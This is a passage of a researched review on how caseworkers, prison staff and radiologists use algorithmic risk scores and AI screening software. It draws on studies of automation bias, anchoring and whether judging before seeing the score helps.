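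Caseworkers found mid-range scores unhelpful, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children placed outside the home at each score, which could have helped teams set a threshold, but they discussed only the 1-to-20 score. Teams paid more attention to very high and very low scores, and the researchers saw nobody question a score that agreed with the team's decision.

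When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually explained why they thought it was wrong. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to old events or to particular risks such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. Some of these criticisms were sound. For example, a team that knew a family was already seeing a social worker had relevant information that the tool lacked.

Other overrides were based on misunderstandings. Caseworkers often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised or lowered the score, but the tool did not use criminal records. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed that a score would be 8, heard that it was 15, and decided to "stick with 8".

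Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, both towards intervention. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a caseworker to look again at some unexplained cuts. The report had not ruled out abuse as their cause. In the other, a score of 20 led a caseworker to alert colleagues who were already dealing with the family. Across all the reports, scores were not significantly related to decisions.

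This is closer to selective adherence than to automation bias, and it isn't clearly good judgment, because the study did not establish which decisions were right. The teams may have rejected bad scores, good ones or a mixture. Judging cases before seeing the score may have kept them from anchoring on it but made them more attached to their own conclusions. The study could not test this because it had no teams that saw the score earlier. The caseworkers were also new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them.

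Review can influence a discussion even without a formal rule like Allegheny's. For example, one team that wanted to close a report worried that a supervisor might overturn the decision "because of the score".

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar focus on extreme scores, but with larger effects, in a trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors received a score with the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for children with the highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, which suggests that attending mainly to extreme scores can still be useful.

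### What discussion adds to a formal rule

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial that provides the best evidence that staff can use a score well without being required to follow it. The trial covered 4,681 children in a Colorado county that Allegheny's paper identifies as Larimer. Teams of about five people reviewed each report. For roughly half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also consult a LASSO-based score from 1 to 20. The score's area under the curve was 0.76, slightly better than the 0.72 reported for Allegheny's tool.

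One team member usually looked up the score after someone had read the allegation aloud. The team then kept talking until everyone agreed on a decision. No score triggered a default or required approval. Training stressed that a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse needed an investigation, while a long history did not justify one if the new allegation fell short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

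Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined measure of possible harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, also fell, though the drop was barely statistically significant. The teams achieved this by investigating more children who were being harmed and fewer who were in better health. They did not carry out more investigations overall or investigate more children with high scores.

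Notes from these meetings suggest that teams with access to the score talked more about family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills think that the score summarised the family's history, which left staff more time to consider the new allegation in light of that history. They also estimated what would have happened if every score above a threshold had required an investigation, and concluded that the teams' decisions were probably better. This comparison depends on statistical assumptions because no team worked under such a rule.

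Larimer's teams saw the score while deliberating, whereas Douglas County's teams saw it after reaching an initial view. This could help explain why the score seems to have been more useful in Larimer, but the counties also differed in tools, staff and timing.

A formal rule cannot add information about the child. Allegheny's approval rule depended on the score that the fault had corrupted, so the rule failed when staff most needed it. The fault did not affect the caller's account. Suppose a score misses 30 of every 100 children in danger, and a screener working from other evidence also misses 30. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same child in only 9 cases. A screener who just follows the score will miss all 30 children that the score misses, and so will a rule triggered by the score. In practice, their mistakes overlap more than this, because scores and screeners draw on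 the same official records.

Discussion can bring out this extra information, as when the Douglas County caseworker questioned the unexplained cuts. But five people who hear the same report don't judge the case independently, and they can share a false belief about how their tool works. A rule is more consistent than discussion, and can require a second review of a case that a tired team would close too quickly.

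Independent judgment also depends on staff who can do the job without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced Allegheny screeners followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked there before the county adopted the tool. Closer agreement does not prove over-reliance, and the senior staff were also much more likely to order investigations overall. But hotlines have high staff turnover, and as people who learned the work without a score leave, the county may lose some of the skill that protected it from the fault.

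## Catalonia's prison risk scores: experiments on judging first

The Douglas County study could not show whether discussing a case before opening the risk score helps, because no team saw the score first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues compared the two orders in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). They modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a risk tool used in Catalonia's prisons. Its users see a calculated risk level and then confirm or change it, without first recording their own.

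Participants judged cases better before they saw a wrong assessment than after, but most of this advantage was gone by their final answers.

### How RisCanvi works

Catalonia introduced RisCanvi in 2009, after public alarm over the release of several people convicted of serious crimes. According to *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), staff use it to estimate five risks: self-harm, violence inside prison, breaking the terms of prison leave, violent reoffending and reoffending of any kind. The results inform decisions about leave, parole and transfers between prisons.

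Staff are supposed to assess each prisoner every six months. A screening version with ten factors rates each risk as low or high. A high rating leads to the full version, which has 43 factors and adds a medium level. But many assessments are missing or out of date. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

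The scores come from simple calculations. According to Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit that the Catalan government commissioned, three of the five risks are scored with points that experts chose in 2010. The models for breaking leave and for general reoffending use logistic regression, which the PSA also appears to use. None of the five uses modern machine learning, although the auditors recommended it and the government planned to update the algorithm in 2025.

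For violence inside prison, the screening version adds 3 points for a history of violence, 3 for behaviour problems in prison, 3 for drug or alcohol problems and 2 for a lack of money. It subtracts 3 points if the person is serving a sentence rather than awaiting trial. The cut-off for high risk is 5 points. Someone with a history of violence and behaviour problems in prison has 6 points (high risk) while awaiting trial, but 3 points (low risk) after sentencing.

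Many of the 43 factors in the full version are matters of opinion, such as whether a prisoner is hostile, impulsive or bad at handling stress. A lawyer, a psychologist, an educator and a social worker are each responsible for the factors in their own field. The software then calculates a risk level, and one of about 100 "validators" decides whether to keep it.

Staff therefore make many judgments before the level appears, but nobody asks them for an overall estimate. A psychologist can rate 14 factors without deciding whether the prisoner is a low, medium or high risk. Changing the calculated level also takes more effort than accepting it because, as Agudo and colleagues note, a different person must approve the change. This gives staff much the same reason to accept the level as Allegheny County's rule on closing flagged reports does.

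### What the agreement rate shows

Staff seldom change the algorithm's risk level. Martínez Garay cites a 2021 press report that they had altered 3.2% of assessments by hand. In AlgorithmWatch's 2021 article *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's result in at least 95% of cases.

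The 2024 audit does not update either figure. In *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds*, Desmarais (2024) quotes the head of Eticas, a company that had carried out its own audit without official access, who said that year there was no inside data on how staff handle the tool's suggestions. Desmarais also reports confusion among frontline staff about how the tool reaches its results.

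Martínez Cristóbal, in a socio-legal study of Spanish risk tools, argues that automation bias has led professionals to disregard their own judgment. The finding that staff changed only 3.2% of assessments fits this claim but does not establish it, partly because most RisCanvi levels are low and few people with a low level reoffend violently. In a sample of 2,514 people released in 2016, 72.8% had a low level for violent reoffending, 16.7% a medium level and 10.5% a high one. If assessments in general had the same mix, staff could have rejected about 30% of high levels, if they changed only those, or none, if they changed only low and medium levels.

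Decisions can also agree with the risk level because staff influence the level. Three lawyers told Martínez Garay's team that prison boards often use RisCanvi to confirm an opinion they already hold. When a board thinks a prisoner is ready for leave, it updates the assessment, and the level falls. The team could not interview prison staff, so nobody knows how common this is, but it would produce a high agreement rate even if staff never deferred to the tool.

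Staff may also agree with RisCanvi often because its risk levels are reasonable. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi with one of its creators, considers it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient.

### Why most "high-risk" prisoners do not reoffend

Agudo and colleagues contrast the low override rate with another figure, that only 18% of people whom RisCanvi rated high risk went on to reoffend. This figure comes from people released in 2010 and concerns violent reoffending. As Martínez Garay explains, it also combines the medium and high levels. Newer results look like this:

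| Year of release | RisCanvi level | Share who reoffended violently |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Medium or high | 17.9% |
| 2014–2016 | High | 18.5% |
| 2015 | High | 16.8% |
| 2015 | Medium or high | 11.5% |

The last two rows are calculated from error rates in Dribia Data Research's audit. Of 2,251 people with a full assessment, 6.76% (about 152) returned to prison for a violent offence. Of these, 27.71% (about 42) were rated high risk, as were 9.93% of everyone else (about 208). So about 42 of the 250 people rated high risk, or 16.8%, returned to prison for a violent offence.

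People rated high risk reoffended at about two and a half times the average rate, so the rating was informative. If "high risk" means a 17% chance of violent reoffending, the rating is accurate when 83 of every 100 people who receive it do not reoffend violently. The 208 high-risk ratings that were not followed by reoffending were therefore not necessarily errors that staff should have caught.

Some people may also have stayed out of trouble because staff acted on the rating, which would make a useful warning look like a false alarm. Dribia Data Research raises this possibility for self-harm, where a high rating can lead to protective measures that prevent it.

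Of the people who later reoffended violently, 72% had not been rated high risk, so accepting a low or medium level can also be a mistake. Neither the agreement rate nor the reoffending rate shows how often staff accepted a level that conflicted with the evidence they had.

### The first experiment: one wrong assessment

Agudo and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both the cases and the AI system's assessments. They recruited 150 people in Spain through a research website. Only 12 reported work or study related to justice. Each participant read about a homicide, a case of threats and a trespass, with seven witness statements per case. Within each case, the statements all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, although two were somewhat ambiguous.

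The supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the system was, because officials who use such systems often don't know either.

One group followed RisCanvi's order. These participants saw the AI assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen that did not show it. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the assessment and confirmed or changed it. Both groups chose between a low, medium or high probability of guilt. Both also answered twice, so the second group had no extra chance to think.

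| Correct answers | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, wrong AI assessment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgment, right AI assessments (both cases correct) | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Answer when confirming or changing the wrong assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Seeing the wrong assessment first was associated with a drop of 29 percentage points in correct judgments, even though the assessment was no longer on the screen, which is consistent with anchoring. But the same influence also helped when the assessments were right, since people who saw them first did much better than those who had not yet seen them.

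The first two rows of the table use different standards, because participants had to judge both cases with right assessments correctly but only one case with a wrong assessment. If answers to the two cases were independent, 35.1% for both implies an accuracy of about 59% on each, and 63.2% implies about 79%. By this rough calculation, a right assessment raised accuracy by 20 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 29.

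The AI system was right in two-thirds of the cases. Out of 100 such cases, people would judge about 62 correctly on their own and 65 after seeing the assessment. Hiding the assessment would therefore have made these participants slightly less accurate. They would be equally accurate with or without the assessment if the system were right about 59% of the time.

Under a sequencing requirement, people still see the score after making their own judgment, so the last row of the table is more relevant for wrong assessments. When participants in the judge-first group saw the wrong assessment, the number with a correct answer fell from 49 to 32 out of 74. They still did 9 percentage points better than the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant. With groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 6-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage for judging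 first.

Only 10 of the 74 participants who judged first adopted the AI's wrong answer, compared with 15 of the 76 who saw the AI's assessment first, an overall over-reliance rate of 16.7%. Far more were left undecided, since 32 people in the judge-first group and 35 in the other group must have chosen "medium", the only other incorrect option.

Compromising on "medium" could still affect a prisoner. Lawyers and a judge told Martínez Garay's team that prosecutors routinely appeal against leave or a move to an open regime when RisCanvi gives a medium or high level. If an official correctly thought a prisoner was low risk but changed to medium after seeing a mistaken high level, the prisoner could stay in prison longer, even though the official would not count as having followed the tool.

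### The second experiment: more cases and a finer scale

The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, most from Mexico, Spain or Chile. They judged nine cases, and the AI system was wrong in three. Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous witness statements to see whether people would follow AI errors even when the right answer was obvious. They registered their plan in advance.

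Participants now gave their own judgment on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a high probability of guilt. The table shows the averages.

| Witness statements and AI assessment | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent, AI wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Guilty, AI wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Innocent, AI right | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Guilty, AI right | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Wrong assessments moved judgments about 9 or 10 points in the wrong direction, and both differences were statistically significant. Right assessments moved judgments 2 to 3.5 points in the right direction, but neither difference was significant when tested separately. The large benefit of right assessments in the first experiment did not reappear.

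Agudo and colleagues infer that correct AI support may be less useful than it seems, but the clear evidence in the case may also explain their result. When five witnesses point to innocence and people already rate guilt at 19 out of 100, a correct assessment can lower that rating only a little, while an incorrect one can raise it a lot. A prison psychologist with a thin or contradictory file might gain much more from a correct score.

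Judging first made almost no difference to the answers people gave when they could see the AI system's assessment. In the judge-first group, 21.1% adopted the AI system's answer in at least one of the three cases where it was wrong, compared with 24.2% of those who saw the AI's answer first. Only 31.3% of the judge-first group and 29.5% of the AI-first group answered all three cases correctly. Neither difference was statistically significant.

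These percentages count people, so they are not over-reliance rates, which count cases. The 32 people who adopted a wrong assessment after seeing the AI first could each have done so one to three times, so their group's over-reliance rate was between 8% and 24%. Requiring three correct answers is also a demanding measure. If the answers were independent, 30% of people meeting it would mean that about two-thirds of individual answers were correct.

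Agudo and colleagues conclude that an AI error can make a decision worse even after an accurate first judgment. Their first experiment supports this well because participants chose from the same three options before and after seeing the error. The second experiment is weaker evidence because participants gave their own judgment on a 0–100 scale but chose from three options for the assisted answer. Its results show that both groups ended with similar accuracy, but not how much accuracy the judge-first group lost.

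The screen design may have contributed to this result. After giving their own judgment, participants in the judge-first group could confirm the AI system's assessment with a button, but to reject it they had to make another choice from a menu. A prison could instead keep the official's recorded level unless the official decided to change it, which would make it easier to stick with an accurate first judgment. The experiments did not test that version.

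The participants were also mostly laypeople deciding whether someone had committed a past crime, and their decisions affected no real defendant. The researchers defend this choice by citing earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, came closer to real prison work by testing a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. According to the study's 2022 version, specifically targeted participants predicted reoffending more accurately than crowdworkers on the same task. Prison staff may therefore respond differently from the people in Agudo and colleagues' experiments.

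### Two ways that judging first could help

Requiring people to make their own estimate before they see the score protects that estimate from anchoring. It could also act as cognitive forcing by interrupting quick, intuitive thinking and making people examine the evidence, which should help them spot a wrong score. Protection from anchoring improves the first estimate, but only better scrutiny of the score would improve the final one. Agudo and colleagues found good evidence that judging first protects against anchoring, but little evidence that it improves scrutiny of the score.

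An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. As Agudo and colleagues describe it, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it with a similar one with less. When the AI system was wrong, people who had decided first performed better and followed its suggestions less often than people who saw them at the start, though they still followed some. Buçinca and colleagues suggested that deciding first had worked as cognitive forcing.

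It isn't clear why the two studies differ. Agudo and colleagues' participants rarely adopted the wrong answer in either order, so there was little over-reliance for judging first to reduce. Their second experiment could also have missed a useful improvement, because chance alone could have produced a difference of about ten percentage points between the groups. The tasks differed too, and people may be less confident in their own answer when estimating carbohydrates to choose ingredients than when judging guilt after five witnesses agree.

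In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested several ways of presenting a risk score to online workers. The pretrial part used real defendants' records and a machine-learning model based on decision trees. Participants estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. In one condition, they made a prediction, saw the model's score and then revised their prediction. Agudo and colleagues report that participants were most accurate in this condition, more so than when they saw the score first or saw no score.

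This suggests that people can judge first and still benefit from good advice. However, the people who revised their predictions considered each defendant twice, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra thought. Green and Chen also found that participants in every condition could not judge their own accuracy or the model's, and did not adjust their reliance on the model to its performance. Participants also used the scores in racially biased ways.

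People who judge first sometimes hardly use the advice. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed only 7% of their predictions. Agudo and colleagues offer two explanations. The researchers had told participants that the program was right 68% of the time, which may have reduced their trust in it, and participants may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already committed to. The experiment had no group that saw the program's prediction first, so it cannot separate these effects.

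Everyone in Kahn and colleagues' study of cadets and Rosbach and colleagues' study of pathologists answered alone first, so both studies have the same limitation. But some pathologists gave up correct answers, which shows that experts, like Agudo and colleagues' participants, can be swayed after judging first.

### Delaying a score is different from reordering evidence

Officials can also control the order in which they see evidence. For example, a forensic expert might examine a fingerprint before learning that the suspect has confessed. This is meant to reduce contextual bias, in which background information changes how someone interprets the evidence. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) found that sequencing case information did not remove this bias.

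Their result is a reason to be cautious about sequencing in general, but it does not show that delaying a risk score is useless. Some piece of evidence always has to come first and can influence how a person reads the rest, whereas a risk score can come after all the evidence. Staff calculate the score from facts already in the file, so they can form a judgment without it and lose no information about the prisoner.

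Other information can still influence psychologists when the score is delayed. A psychologist who knows that a prisoner committed a notorious murder may rate the prisoner as more hostile for that reason, and that rating feeds into the RisCanvi level. If the psychologist also makes an independent estimate, the same bias can affect both the estimate and the level, so agreement between them would be falsely reassuring.

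Judging first is also harder with RisCanvi because staff repeat the assessment every six months. An official who judges before seeing the new risk level may still remember the old one, which can anchor the judgment just as strongly. A strict rule that officials judge first would have to hide the previous level or assign the first judgment to someone who had not seen it. Hiding it would withhold useful information about how the prisoner's risk has changed.

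If staff recorded their first judgment before rating the 43 factors, they could adjust the ratings to produce the level they wanted, much as the lawyers say boards already do. It would be safer to lock the ratings, record an overall judgment and only then calculate the level. Prisons would then also have a record of how often staff initially disagreed with RisCanvi and how much the level changed their judgments, which the 3.2% figure doesn't measure.

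Agudo and colleagues propose a further safeguard in which a person would decide first, the AI system would provide a second opinion, and another person or a committee would examine any disagreement. This would address the weakness in their results, since an official who has seen a wrong assessment would no longer make the final decision. They did not test the proposal, and the same wrong assessment could sway the final reviewer. The procedure would also miss mistakes shared by the official and the system, because nobody would examine cases in which the two agreed.

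### What judging first costs

The main drawback is that officials may lose some of the benefit of correct advice. Suppose requiring officials to judge first reduces the share of wrong scores they follow from 90% to 70%, and the share of right scores they follow from 90% to 85%. The decisions are yes or no, so rejecting a right score is always a mistake.

| Right scores per 100 | Errors prevented | Errors caused | Net effect |
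|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 fewer errors |
| 80 | 4 | 4 | No change |
| 90 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 more errors |

These figures are invented, but they show why the same requirement can help with a mediocre tool and do harm with a very good one. In general, it reduces errors only if

score's error rate × fall in wrong scores followed > score's accuracy × fall in right scores followed

No experiment described here provides all the figures needed for this comparison. Agudo and colleagues do not report how accurate the judge-first group was after seeing the correct assessments. The 35.1% in their first experiment was measured before this group saw any advice, and many may have corrected their mistakes afterwards. Green and Chen's result suggests that people can judge first without losing the benefit of the advice, at least for online workers making risk predictions.

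Officials can lose the benefit of a more accurate score by sticking too stubbornly to their first judgments. If officials are right in 60 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a score is right in 68, and the two disagree in 30, then the score must be right in 19 of those 30 and the officials in 11. Always switching to the score would produce 8 more correct decisions, but switching in only 7 of the 30 cases, chosen at random, would produce about 2 more. The Douglas County caseworker who stuck with a guess of 8 despite a score of 15 may have been stubborn in this way, or may have had good reasons.

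The evidence that committing to a judgment first makes people stubborn is mixed. Many of Agudo and colleagues' participants gave up a correct judgment as soon as they saw a wrong assessment. Whether commitment makes people too rigid probably depends on how confident they are and how much they trust the tool, so a prison service would need to test a judge-first rule with its own staff.

Judging first could add little time where staff already study the file closely. Dribia Data Research analysed 104,604 full RisCanvi assessments from 2010 to 2021. If recording a judgment for all five risks had added five minutes to each assessment, it would have taken about 8,700 hours in total. That is about 730 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job, in a system that about 750 people use every day. But the five minutes are a guess, and resolving disagreements could take much longer than recording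 them.

Zerilli and colleagues warn that users may also resent the extra step of judging first, though professionals do seem to want help from algorithms. In focus groups for Portela and colleagues' study, professionals rejected full automation but saw value in using an algorithm for training, standardisation and double-checking difficult cases. Double-checking fits well with judging first because it needs an initial judgment to check. But staff who see the requirement to judge first as paperwork could comply by copying the risk level from six months earlier, which would make the old score the starting point for the new decision.

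## Breast screening: reading the image before seeing the software's result

Medicine had a judge-first rule long before Agudo and colleagues tested one on assessments modelled on RisCanvi. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. Radiologists were to read the images themselves before looking at the marks. Screening also produces better evidence than courts or prisons can, because later tests and diagnoses usually reveal who had cancer.

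### The second-reader rule

According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the ImageChecker M1000 was meant to point out suspicious areas to the radiologist "after the initial reading has been completed", which is known as using software as a "second reader". Early programs of this kind analysed digitised X-ray film and marked the image but did not score the whole case.

The main purpose was to reduce oversights, or errors of omission. Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* reproduces the FDA's file on a rival product, MammoReader, which the FDA approved in 2002 with the same wording. In tests, MammoReader marked a cancer in 89% of 465 cancer cases, so a radiologist who looked only at the areas it marked would have missed the other 11%. The software also put an average of 3.3 false marks on each normal examination.

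The wording included no instruction to record the first reading, so it would have been hard to check whether radiologists had done one. There is little evidence on how many did. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) mentions wide variation in how radiologists used the software. But the study, like other large ones from the period, compared readings with and without the software and did not track when radiologists looked at the marks. In some clinical studies, radiologists recorded an unaided reading and then an aided one, but they did so because the research procedure required it.

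In March 2017 the FDA approved PowerLook Tomo Detection, a program for three-dimensional mammograms, for use during the reading instead of only afterward. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) states that no other detection software for mammograms worked this way at the time. The manufacturer's main study, with 20 radiologists and 240 cases, aimed to show that radiologists read faster with the software and were at most slightly less accurate. It did not have to show that they found more cancers.

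FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a non-binding guide for manufacturers, covers both orders and lists timing among the factors that may affect doctors' performance. It recommends testing each product in the order in which doctors will use it.

### Did the early software help?

Seven US screening facilities introduced the ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002. Their results before and after were disappointing.

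| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women called back for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Share of cancers that radiologists caught | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The rises in recalls and biopsies were too large to be due to chance, but the small improvements in finding cancer could easily have been. Only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the study could have missed a real benefit.

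Lehman and colleagues had far more data, from 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience with it does not explain the result. The software was widely used by then, partly because Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had raised its payments for using it in 2002.

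False marks are a plausible reason for the failure. Even on the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues discuss, for every 1,000 women the software would reveal one extra cancer and produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to dismiss thousands of false marks and still act on the one that showed the extra cancer.

Missing marks may also have done harm. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result, but they cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to flag certain visible lesions when the software had left them unmarked. If radiologists had finished an unaided reading and kept to it, a missing mark should have made no difference. Some may have skipped the unaided reading, or changed their minds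 because the lack of a mark reassured them.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial, was more favourable to the software. It concluded that one radiologist with the software could be an alternative to two radiologists. The American studies made a different comparison, testing whether the software improved on ordinary practice.

None of these studies compared looking at the marks last with looking at them first, so they cannot show whether the second-reader rule worked. They do show that having the rule officially in place did not make a weak tool useful.

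### Wrong suggestions and experienced radiologists

Better software creates a different risk, because radiologists have more reason to trust it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

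| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists still got 55% of the ratings wrong, compared with 80% for the inexperienced group. These figures are upper limits on the over-reliance rate, because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and choose another wrong category.

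The table compares how the radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions. It does not show how they would have done with no suggestion, so part of the gap could be because the right suggestions helped them. The AI system was also simulated, so we cannot infer from the results how often radiologists follow a real system's mistakes.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI annotations. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without the marks to 23% with them. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. This is weak evidence that expertise gives complete protection, because each group gave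 only 30 ratings per condition and experts were not completely protected in the mammogram experiment.

### Where the AI result enters the reading

Modern screening software uses deep learning to give each examination a suspicion score. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to use the software: as an assistant that gives advice during the reading, as a triage tool that sorts cases, or as an independent reader that replaces one of two radiologists. A clinic can also set the software to show an alert only after a normal reading.

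| Workflow | What the radiologist knows of the AI result before judging | How bias could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant during the reading | The score or the marks | Anchoring on a wrong result |
| Triage | Which group the case is in | Reading more or less strictly because the group contains more or fewer cancers than usual |
| Alert after a normal reading | Nothing | Giving up a correct reading after a false alert |
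| Independent reader | Nothing | Deferring to the AI result later, when people settle disagreements |

MASAI, a randomised trial, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial's early results showed 20% more cancers found, with a plausible range from no change to 50% more. Recalls rose slightly, from 2.0% to 2.2% of women. These results reflect the combined effect of AI and fewer readings, so they cannot isolate the effect of knowing which group a case is in.

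The independent-reader workflow resembles the procedure that Agudo and colleagues proposed for prisons, in which a person and an AI system judge separately and someone else examines disagreements. Eisemann and colleagues cite the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulates replacing the second reader in British screening with Google's system, and estimates that this would cut reading time by 32% and find 17.7% more cancers. But when the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they found that its cut-off needed adjusting to the new images.

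### PRAIM: an alert after a normal reading

The best evidence on late alerts comes from PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study was observational because the 119 radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to use the AI software or their ordinary viewer.

In German screening, two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, where they decide whether to recall the woman for tests.

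The software, made by Vara, scores each examination from 0 to 1. It tags roughly the least suspicious 60% as "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists can see the tag before they start reading. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it shows nothing unless the radiologist records a normal reading. An alert then appears, shows the suspicious area, and prompts the radiologist to keep or change the decision. The software therefore enforces this order, which the FDA's wording left to the radiologist.

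Among the 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with the software, the alerts worked out like this:

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Score above the alert threshold | 3,959 |
| Radiologist recorded a normal reading and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts, so they were not simply obeying the software. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with an alert, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues state that the 204 cancers would have been missed without the alerts, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

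According to the table, radiologists accepted 873 of the 2,029 alerts that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, which gives a rough over-reliance rate of 43%. The true rate would be higher if some of the rejected alerts pointed to real cancers. Following 43% of wrong outputs could be disastrous in a courtroom, but here accepting an alert only sent the images to a conference, which decided against recall about half the time.

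After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. That is an increase of 17.6%, with a plausible range from 5.7% to 30.8%. They recalled about the same number of women, 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

Without the adjustment, the figures were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000. Some radiologists read the examinations with "normal" tags in the AI viewer, then switched to their ordinary viewer for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom and made it easier to share notes at the conference. This left the comparison group with more of the suspicious cases. To adjust for this, the researchers gave most weight to cases that were about equally likely to end up in either group, and several checks supported the result. Random assignment would still have been more convincing, and Vara was one of the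 organisations behind the study.

Detecting more cancers may also lead to more unnecessary treatment. The increase of one cancer per 1,000 women included 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Longer follow-up is needed to show how much women benefit.

### How blind was the first reading?

The German radiologists could see the software's "normal" tags before making their own judgments, so they also knew which examinations lacked one. Across the whole study, doctors diagnosed cancer in about 0.17 of every 1,000 tagged examinations and 14.2 of every 1,000 untagged ones, a more than 80-fold difference. A radiologist who noticed a missing tag therefore had good reason to look harder.

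The tags could also encourage radiologists to look less closely. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that labelling examinations "normal" may reduce false alarms by exploiting automation bias. In the AI group, the conference recalled 1,905 women despite a "normal" tag, and doctors found cancer in 20 of them that would have been missed if the conference had followed the tag. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with fewer than three for the accepted alerts.

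PRAIM therefore combined an early hint about probably healthy women with a late alert about suspicious images. No group saw the alert at the start, so the study shows that a late alert can be useful, but not that it works better than an early one.

### Anchoring without a changed diagnosis

An alert shown after the radiologist has read the image can still bias their judgment towards a wrong result. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues helps to distinguish this effect from outright automation bias. Experts estimated tumour cell percentages first alone and later with AI help. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for a type of DNA test.

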